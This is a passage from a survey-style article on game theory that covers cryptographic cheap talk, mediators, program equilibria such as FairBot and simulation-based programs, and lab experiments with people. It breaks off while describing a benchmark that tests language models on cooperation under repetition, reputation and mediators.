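*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) identifies exactly which correlated equilibria two players can implement without empty threats. Every recommendation must be worth at least as much to the player who receives it as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. If one player quits the protocol, the other can then punish by switching to the quitter's worst Nash equilibrium, which neither player has a reason to leave. The private signal in Chicken meets this condition, since the worst recommendation is worth 1 and each driver's worst Nash equilibrium is worth 0. Punishing is also attractive in Chicken, because the punisher gets 3. But the drivers need to agree about who quit, because if the connection fails and each blames the other, both drive on and crash.

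Other games do not meet this condition. Suppose a correlated equilibrium pays a player 10 on average but only 6 after one of the recommendations, and the game's only Nash equilibrium pays 8. A player who receives that recommendation would prefer the punishment, which is to play the Nash equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues constructed such games for every number of actions per player from four upwards. Both players prefer the correlated equilibrium to any Nash equilibrium, but no protocol can credibly deliver its payoffs.

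Changing the order in which players learn their recommendations does not help. The player who learns last has nothing left to interrupt, but can still send the other player a complete record of what they have seen. Once the first player knows the second's recommendation, the two can stably play only a Nash equilibrium or an average of several, which pays the second player at least as much as their worst Nash equilibrium. Releasing both recommendations gradually fails for the same reason. *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, by Lepinski, Micali, Peikert and Shelat, uses special physical channels to let all players learn their results at the same instant. This prevents early stopping, but a player who can talk afterwards can still reveal what they learned.

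### Dependence on limits to computation

A driver with unlimited computing power could decrypt the list and see the whole draw. The protocol is therefore only a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player using a reasonably fast program can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. "Negligible" means the gain shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$ as the security parameter $k$ (roughly the key length) grows.

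Two players with no outside help cannot avoid cryptographic assumptions. Hubáček and colleagues showed that players who take turns sending messages can need them even to replace a public coin, since whoever speaks last could otherwise bias the result. In one of their games, any protocol that reproduces a fair coin implies that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

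The private signal requires more. In a version of Chicken where mutual cooperation pays 15 each, a crash pays 0, and a lone defector gets 21 while the other gets 6, the best signal pays 14 each. Only a draw with three equally likely outcomes achieves this, and it leaves a driver who hears "cooperate" exactly indifferent about obeying. If the protocol's messages gave any usable hint about the other driver's recommendation, the driver could profit by disobeying whenever the hint suggested that the other would cooperate. The protocol must therefore hide the other recommendation from any fast program. Two parties who can do that can also build oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a bit reaches the receiver half the time and the sender never learns whether it arrived. Oblivious transfer is enough to support secure two-party computation in general.

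These assumptions are modest for a one-shot game. The encryption has to hold only until both drivers have acted, so someone who breaks it a year later gains nothing from the old transcript.

### Conversation among more than two players

Players can do without encryption if others help them hide information. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) illustrates this with three players and a list of outcomes. The first player secretly picks two shuffles of the list, and the second secretly picks an item. The first shuffle turns that item into the chosen outcome, so neither player knows the outcome. The first player tells the second only the combined effect of both shuffles. The second applies it to the secret item and sends the disguised result to the third player. The first player sends the third a table that translates each disguised item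 into an action for the third player, so the third player learns only that action.

This simple scheme does not stop anyone from lying. Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can replace the mediator. In his protocol, two players send each message to a third. If the copies differ, the recipient alerts the group, which checks the record and punishes the liar. Françoise Forges extended the result in 1990 to games with private information, in which the mediator also collects reports. The two drivers in Chicken could use Bárány's method with the help of two bystanders.

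Gerardi notes that the punishment in Bárány's method may not be credible, and that a player who receives conflicting messages may prefer to keep quiet. His scheme, for five or more players, has three players send each message, so the recipient can follow the majority and no punishment is needed. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) reduces the minimum to four players while keeping every step credible. All these schemes draw from a finite list, so they can produce only rational probabilities, such as the thirds in Chicken. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) describes a scheme for irrational probabilities that needs at least five players.

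Three players are a harder case. Ben-Porath (2003), in *Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information*, claimed that three players can replace the mediator if they can punish deviations with a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every type of every player. His protocol ended after a fixed number of rounds. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, proved that no such protocol can work for all three-player games, because at some point before the end the threat of punishment stops deterring deviations. Three players can still replace the mediator, at least in the ordinary Nash sense, if the conversation has no fixed limit. Heller, Solan and Tomala showed in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that three players are also enough when all players have the same information at every moment.

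### Coalitions and delays

A bystander who secretly works for one driver would defeat the two-bystander scheme. In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern began to study how many players a group needs to withstand up to $k$ players who collude for gain and up to $t$ others with unknown aims, who may only want to cause damage. The thresholds below apply when every pair of players has a private channel. Abraham and colleagues later showed that these thresholds cannot be lowered in general.

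| Players needed | Conditions | $k=1$, $t=0$ | $k=1$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $3k+3t$ | None | 4 | 7 |
| More than $2k+3t$ | Known payoffs and an available punishment | 3 | 6 |
| More than $2k+2t$ | Broadcasts to everyone, small error allowed | 3 | 5 |
| More than $k+3t$ | Cryptography, small error allowed | 2 | 5 |
| More than $k+t$ | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys, small error allowed | 2 | 3 |

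Two drivers and two bystanders can withstand one self-interested deviator without cryptography or punishments. If a driver might have recruited a bystander, the group must withstand two deviators ($k = 2$), which requires seven people.

These thresholds concern Nash equilibrium, so they may rely on threats that players would not carry out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that more than $3k$ players are enough even when every threat must be credible. The proof assigns beliefs to any coalition that receives an improper message. The coalition believes that the sender deviated only towards the coalition and that everyone else is still following the plan, so it expects no gain from deviating.

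Delays raise the number of players needed, because a player waiting for a message cannot tell whether it is late or was never sent. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, found that more than $4k+4t$ players are enough when messages can take any length of time, or more than $3k+3t$ if the group accepts a small chance of error. A deviator could also leave the others waiting forever. One remedy is for each player to leave a kind of will that orders a punishment if the conversation never finishes, though this works only if someone can execute the will.

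Players who replace the mediator with a protocol must still trust that nobody can intercept their private channels and, at the lowest threshold, must also trust whoever maintains the directory of keys. Abraham and colleagues accept this, but argue that online groups with constantly changing membership may find such infrastructure easier to trust than a mediator, and may not have time to hire one.

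## The Prisoner's Dilemma with signals, mediators and programs

A signal cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it comes from a mediator or from a cryptographic protocol. In Chicken, a driver obeys the recommendation "cooperate" only if $p \le -d\,q$, where $p$ is the probability that both drivers cooperate, $q$ is the probability that only this one does, and $d$ is the payoff of mutual defection. Setting $d = 1$ turns Chicken into the Prisoner's Dilemma and the condition into $p + q \le 0$. Probabilities cannot be negative, so both must be zero, and in the only correlated equilibrium, both players always defect.

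Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so nothing that a player learns about the other's action makes cooperation worthwhile.

The same holds in any game with a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative beats whatever the others do. If $a_i'$ strictly dominates $a_i$, every difference $u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})$ in the obedience inequality is negative. The inequality requires the probability-weighted sum of these differences to be at least zero, which is possible only if every weight is zero, so no correlated equilibrium recommends $a_i$. Asking players to accept the recommendations in advance doesn't help when one action is dominant, because a player who refuses and always plays the dominant action does better whenever the mediator would have recommended anything else.

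### A mediator that acts for the players

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) gave the mediator one more power. Players may hand over the right to act on their behalf, and the mediator acts for those who do, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand. It has no control over anyone who prefers to play directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for the one who delegates if the other does not. Each player then has three options:

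| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 1 if the other player also delegates. If both delegate, each gets 2 and neither can gain by withdrawing.

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues call this a mediated equilibrium in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. They rank such mediators as more powerful than correlated equilibrium but less powerful than a central authority. In Chicken, the best private signal gave each driver 5/3, but the rule above gives each 2, because a driver who refuses to delegate meets a car that will not swerve and gets at most 0. The threat is also more credible than the punishments in the cryptographic protocols, because the driver who would suffer in the crash has already handed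 control to the mediator and cannot back out.

An acting mediator is weaker than a central authority because players can refuse to delegate to it. It cannot push a player who refuses below their minmax payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in Chicken, so nobody will delegate for less than that.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups of players who deviate together. Suppose each of three players can pay 2 to give everyone, including themselves, a benefit of 1. Contributing leaves a player 1 worse off whatever the others do, so not contributing is dominant, yet each would get 3 − 2 = 1 if all contributed. Let the mediator contribute for all three if all delegate, and for nobody otherwise. Two players who leave together cannot both get more than 0, so they have no reason to leave. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that mediators can provide this kind of stability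 in a wide class of settings.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The players can also cooperate without a common mediator if each has a commitment device, which fixes their action in advance as a function of the other player's device. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) illustrates this with a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer has the same consequences as delegating in the table above, so both spouses can hire one and get 2 each.

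Even simple conditional commitments can be hard to make consistent with each other. In another of their examples, two shops each advertise a television at 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor's price by 50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

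Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting devices respond only to other devices, not to the resulting actions. They also require every pair of devices to produce a definite outcome. A newspaper could enforce this by making each shop print a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. Both shops would then sell at 450.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) proves a folk theorem for two-player games in which each player can commit to a device that chooses an action based on the other player's device. Any payoffs the players could reach with a shared random draw are equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game, as long as neither player gets less than their minmax payoff. Commitment is voluntary, because each player can still choose an ordinary action that does not depend on the other's device.

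The theorem allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player defects half the time and the second always cooperates, so the first gets 2.5 and the second gets 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

Some of these payoffs require a shared random draw, which the devices can produce themselves. For example, suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If both enter, they earn 1 each, and if neither does, they earn nothing. Entering is dominant, but a fair draw for the right to enter would give each firm an expected payoff of 5. The highest equal payoff they can get by randomising independently is 25/9 each, or about 2.8. To make the draw, each firm puts a secretly chosen number between 0 and 1 in its device. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number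 part and use the remainder to decide which firm enters. If one firm chooses its number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other firm chose.

### Programs that look for an exact copy

A computer program is a natural commitment device, because it can take another program's code as input. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each would like to keep their own space closed while the other shares.

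Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same idea in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz extended it to games with any number of players. In the general version, the program specifies an intended action for each player and a punishment for anyone who deviates. If one player's program differs, the other programs hold that player to their minmax payoff. Any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, and that give each player at least their minmax payoff, are then equilibrium payoffs. The requirement to randomise independently excludes the expected payoff of 5 that each firm could get from a fair draw.

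Exact matching can fail even when both programs are written in the same language, since an extra blank space is enough to turn cooperation into defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know them in advance and make sure they accept the new program in return.

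### Programs that search for proofs

Barasz and colleagues studied a program they call FairBot, which examines what its opponent does and ignores how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. They credit the central result about FairBot to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the opponent does.

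Two copies of the program cooperate with each other. This is hard to guess, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked, around 95 per cent predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both copies would defect.

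The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box X$ for "there is a proof of $X$". Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove $\Box X \to X$, it can also prove $X$. Let $C$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of $C$ would also show each program that the other cooperates, which is what each is looking for, so it would make both of them cooperate. Anyone can establish this by reading the code, so the system can prove $\Box C \to C$. By Löb's theorem it can then prove $C$, and the programs find that proof. The reasoning behind the theorem goes as follows:

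1. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that means "if there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard way of coding such self-reference in arithmetic.
2. Suppose that $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\Psi$ has one. Together with what $\Psi$ states, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate makes both cooperate, as the code shows. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
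4. That conclusion is $\Psi$ itself, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of $\Psi$.
5. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The self-referring sentence makes the argument finite, so the system never has to work through an endless chain of one program proving that the other proves something about it.

Critch and colleagues also considered a seemingly more lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, because defection is now the action that requires a proof.

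They left open what happens when FairBot meets the lenient program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their proof system, swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while the lenient program cooperates and gets 0.

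Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had given, as an easy exercise, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against every opponent. An "if" statement with a false premise counts as true, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement, which would make the program defect. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. If specialists can misjudge a program a few lines long, it is risky to assume that players will always choose the program that serves them best.

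No computer can search through every possible proof, so a usable version stops at some maximum proof length. Critch and colleagues show that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Trying strings in alphabetical order would take exponentially long, but a player who already knows the relevant proof can put it first. A harder problem is that the search fails when the opponent's code is too tangled to analyse, so the program defects even if the opponent would have cooperated.

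FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, getting 2 where it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The second check needs a stronger proof system. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which requires assuming that FairBot's proof system contains no contradiction.

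### Programs that simulate each other

If two programs each run the other's code and copy the result, they run forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately and the earlier ones copy it, so both players cooperate with certainty. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each player's program leads to a chain of nine simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

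The randomness gives an unconditional defector an opening. The simulating program cooperates with it with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector gets

$$3\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon$$

on average. This is less than 2 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. Defecting only some of the time does not help either. An opponent that cooperates with probability $c$ gets $1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)c$, which is highest at $c = 1$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. Players therefore want $\varepsilon$ to be small, but the simulations take longer as it shrinks.

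The table below gives the payoffs of the three kinds of program against different opponents, with the program's own payoff first. "Proof search" refers to FairBot.

| | Exact copy | Copy in different words | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Proof search** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Simulation** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 − ε, 1 + 2ε |

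FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld later explained that playing against the simulating program is much like playing against a copy of oneself, because the program usually repeats whatever its opponent does.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation works even when a program is too opaque for anyone to prove much about it. Simulation is harder with three players, because a program that simulates both of the others starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so for small $\varepsilon$ the number can grow without bound. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this but loses information. If the simulated player defects, the program cannot determine whether that player defected first or was punishing the third player.

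A shared sequence of random numbers solves both problems. Each program uses it to determine how many imaginary rounds have taken place, and simulates the others only in earlier rounds, so the process always ends. Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff. They also proved that simulating programs cannot match the full range of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared randomness. A shared random signal achieves nothing by itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can extend what programs achieve in other games.

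### When programs see only part of each other

Players will often know something about each other's programs without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. The distribution depends on the opponent's actual program, and it can reveal everything, nothing or something in between.

Their main theorem identifies when such information is useless. Suppose each player can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. The pure equilibria, in which no one randomises over programs, then have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. If both programs cooperated, either player could gain by switching to a look-alike that defects,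 because the opponent would still cooperate. Even detailed information about a program is therefore useless if it does not constrain what the program will do. For instance, testing a program on sample cases does not protect a player if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues then used simulations to study intermediate amounts of information. They had eight programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. A program cooperated if it assigned a probability of at least $\alpha$ to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information, so a higher $\alpha$ means more caution.

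Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With information based on how similarly the programs behaved and $\alpha = 0.8$, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation at 0.48. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the information was based on similarity of code. With $\alpha = 1$, cooperation required complete transparency.

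Cooperation would probably be harder to achieve outside the simulation than these thresholds suggest. Players had only eight programs to choose from, so a player who wanted to defect could not write a convincing imitation of a cooperative program. The theorem implies that cooperation would disappear if players could always write such imitations. Some results also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

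### What the players must trust, see and enforce

Signals, acting mediators and programs make different demands on the players:

| | What players must trust | What must be visible | What must be binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | The mediator draws with the announced odds and keeps recommendations private | The odds, and to each player only their own recommendation | Nothing |
| **Acting mediator** | The mediator follows the announced rule | The rule, and to the mediator, who has delegated | The decision to delegate |
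| **Programs** | The code on display is the code that runs | Each program, at least enough to predict its action | The action that the program chooses |

Signals require no enforcement because they recommend only what players already want to do, so they cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player wants to defect. Mediators and programs can, because the players give up the chance to reconsider. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out their choices, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma something must have that authority, because once both programs have chosen to cooperate, each player would rather ignore the result and defect. Programs therefore still need an enforcer, like the sheriff whom Fearon's gunslingers lacked, but the players choose their own terms and the enforcer only has to make sure that each program's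 choice takes effect.

An acting mediator and a pair of programs can achieve the same payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the choice between them depends on which requirements are easier to meet. With a mediator, the players do not need to read each other's plans, and cooperation cannot fail because their rules are written differently. But both players must trust the same party with their decisions. Programs do not need a common agent, but they expose each player's strategy. The analysis of programs above also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* drops this assumption and studies programs in games with private information.

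### Defection and incompatible commitments

None of these arrangements guarantees cooperation. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other cannot do better than 1, so two such programs are in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, whatever information the programs can access. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium with the acting mediator. If one player defects without delegating, the other gets 1 by either defecting or delegating, and so gains nothing by delegating. This equilibrium is fragile, since a player loses nothing by delegating and gains if the other player also delegates.

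Disagreement over which cooperative outcome to choose is harder to resolve. Suppose each player considers two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The hard program cooperates only 60 per cent of the time and defects completely unless the other program always cooperates with it. The soft program accepts these terms from a hard program and cooperates fully with another soft one. The expected payoffs are:

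| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Hard** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, since the best response to a soft program is the hard one and vice versa. Commitment has made cooperation possible, but the players now have to coordinate on its terms. If each expects the other to give way, both submit the hard program and get 1, as they would have without programs. Clifton warns about such incompatible demands, and the warning applies to any folk theorem that permits several efficient outcomes.

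A signal can help at this stage. If the players can choose only between these two programs and randomise independently, the symmetric equilibrium gives each about 1.47. A mediator could instead recommend the soft program to both players with probability 0.2, and to only the first or only the second with probability 0.4 each, recommending the other program to the remaining player. Both players would be willing to obey, and each would average 1.84. The mediator would need to deliver its recommendations before either player had committed.

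Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a different remedy, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. The players jointly change the instructions to their programs, or to whoever else acts for them, so that no player ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the programs would have played. The players only have to agree on a less damaging outcome for cases in which their programs clash, not on how to divide the gains from cooperation.

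For example, suppose that in Chicken the two drivers' programs could brake at the last moment, turning a crash worth −1 to each driver into a scrape worth −0.5. Each program would first choose between swerving and driving on as before, treating a collision as worth −1. If both programs contained the braking clause and chose to drive on, they would both brake. If the original programs each swerved half the time, each driver's expected payoff would rise from 1 to 1.125. Neither driver would be worse off, however often the original programs would have crashed.

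The improvement is safe only if the clause does not change how the programs, or the players who write them, make the original choice. If the drivers took the milder collision into account, they would have more reason to drive on. In the symmetric equilibrium, each would swerve only a third of the time and get an average of 2/3, less than before they made collisions safer. A player might also write a more aggressive program because the clause made a collision less harmful. When several outcomes could replace the collision, the players may disagree about which to adopt, since one may favour the row driver and another the column driver.

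## Experiments with people and with language models

A driver in Chicken has good reason to obey a recommendation only if the other driver is likely to obey too. The theory assumes the other driver will obey, but a real player has to judge how likely that is. Experimenters have tested recommendations on people in games like Chicken. More recently, researchers have studied what makes language models (programs that generate text and can act as agents for their users) cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

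### When people follow recommendations

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, privately recommended actions to people playing this version of Chicken:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 39, 39 | 9, 48 |
| **Defect** | 48, 9 | 3, 3 |

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested recommendations that called for mutual cooperation a quarter of the time and each one-sided outcome three-eighths of the time. If everyone followed them, each player would average about 31.1 points, compared with 28.5 from a public coin. People followed them roughly 80 per cent of the time and earned well above the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff, though less than 31.1.

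These odds gave players no incentive to obey "cooperate". When a player hears it, there is a 60 per cent chance that the other player heard "defect". If the other player always obeys, cooperating and defecting both yield 21 points on average. If the other player obeys only 80 per cent of the time, defecting yields slightly more, at 22.8 points against 22.2.

In Cason and Sharma's experiment, people followed the recommendations when they played against a computer that always obeyed. This might have been because they felt differently about a computer's payoff than about a person's, but they still obeyed in another treatment where a human participant received the computer's earnings. The disobedience between humans therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what the other player expected and would do, not from concern about the other player's payoff.

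Following those recommendations also paid more on average than following a public coin, so people might have obeyed any advice that sounded profitable. Duffy and Feltovich tested this by varying the odds of each recommendation. In their version of Chicken, mutual cooperation paid 7 each, mutual defection paid 0 each, and a lone defector got 9 while the other player got 3. The mixed Nash equilibrium pays 5.4 each. The 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents, and earned a dollar per point in two randomly chosen rounds. The experimenters announced the odds, gave the actions neutral names and used a quiz to make sure everyone knew the recommendations were optional.

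| Recommendations | Both cooperate | Exactly one cooperates | Both defect | Payoff if all obey | Obeyed | Obeyed by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

"Obeyed by chance" is how often players would have done as recommended if they had ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium. The first three sets of odds are correlated equilibria, but the "very good" set is not, because a player who hears "cooperate" expects about 6.6 from obeying and 8 from defecting.

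People followed the good and Nash recommendations far more often than chance, and they largely ignored the other two. By the last five rounds, obedience had risen to 76 per cent with the good recommendations and fallen to 51 per cent with the very good ones. People were therefore unlikely to be just trying to please the experimenters or chasing the highest promised payoff. Duffy and Feltovich concluded that people follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and give players more than they would otherwise get.

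The second condition is puzzling, since obeying the bad recommendations is also a best response to a player who obeys. The explanation may be that a little disobedience removes the incentive to obey. In this game, defecting is a best response only if the other player cooperates at least 60 per cent of the time. With the bad recommendations, a player told to defect would face cooperation 67 per cent of the time if the other player always obeyed. At the rates of obedience in the experiment, the figure is 59.5 per cent, so defecting is no longer a best response. With the good recommendations, obeying either one is still a best response at the observed rates. The bad recommendations therefore differed from the good ones both in the payoffs they offered and in how much disobedience it took to remove the incentive to obey, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

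Following the recommendations did not raise people's payoffs much. They averaged 5.44 with the good recommendations and 5.39 in rounds without any, and the payoff differences between the four treatments were not statistically significant. Private signals did not produce the extra gain they should bring over a public coin.

Obeying the mediator is not the only equilibrium either. If each player expects the other to ignore the recommendations, ignoring them is a best response. *Coordination via correlation*, a study of a related game in which the players prefer different equilibria, points out that a signal can therefore make coordination harder, because it adds new equilibria to the old ones.

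People seem to understand recommendations better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2023) asked participants to design recommendations for robots that would obey only when doing so maximised the robots' own expected payoffs. Most participants found recommendations that the robots would follow in Chicken, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they failed to see that no robot would follow a recommendation to cooperate.

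Conversation can also correlate people's actions. In an experiment by Moreno and Wooders that Duffy and Feltovich describe, three players each chose heads or tails. Two allies won if all three choices matched, and the third player won otherwise. Before choosing, players could send messages to one or both of the others. The two allies' choices were highly correlated.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had pairs of people negotiate over a resource. Each person knew privately how strong they would be in a conflict. Some pairs sent messages to each other, while others reported to a mediator who could only recommend a settlement. People were more truthful with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, pairs with a mediator did not settle peacefully more often.

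### Allowing for some disobedience

People often disobey recommendations, so an accurate description of their behaviour has to allow for this. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, do so by loosening the obedience inequality. Player $i$ may forgo a gain of up to $\gamma_{i,a_i}$, called the slack, by obeying the recommendation $a_i$, where the gain is weighted by how often the mediator makes that recommendation. Many distributions usually satisfy this condition, so Zhao et al. select the most spread-out one (the one with maximum entropy). The result is a correlated equilibrium when every slack is zero, and every cell of the table becomes equally likely when the slacks are very large.

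They compared this model with a standard one in which players choose better actions more often but do so independently of each other. Their model came closer to human play in a set of twelve games. It also did better overall on games between OpenAI's language models, for which they collected 201,600 decisions. The standard model did better on data they had constructed by combining human and AI choices as if these were independent.

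This is weak evidence that players coordinate without a signal. In a game with two actions each, the new model has four slacks to fit to the data, whereas the standard one has at most two parameters. Duffy and Feltovich tested directly for correlation in their rounds without recommendations. They found it in only 6 of 64 blocks of play at the 10 per cent significance level, about as many as chance would produce.

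### Mediators and contracts for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several routes to cooperation on the same set of language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

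The models played four games in which self-interest leads to a poor outcome. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used above. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can contribute one unit, and the total is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, so contributors get back only half of the unit they put in. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 dollars, and the other earns the lower price minus 2 dollars, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2 dollars.

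Without help, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again and remembered recent rounds. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a player could expect four more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 now but can cost 1 in each later round if the other player retaliates.
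- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see their partner's record. In a fuller version, they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Acting mediator.** Each model proposed a rule for a mediator, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
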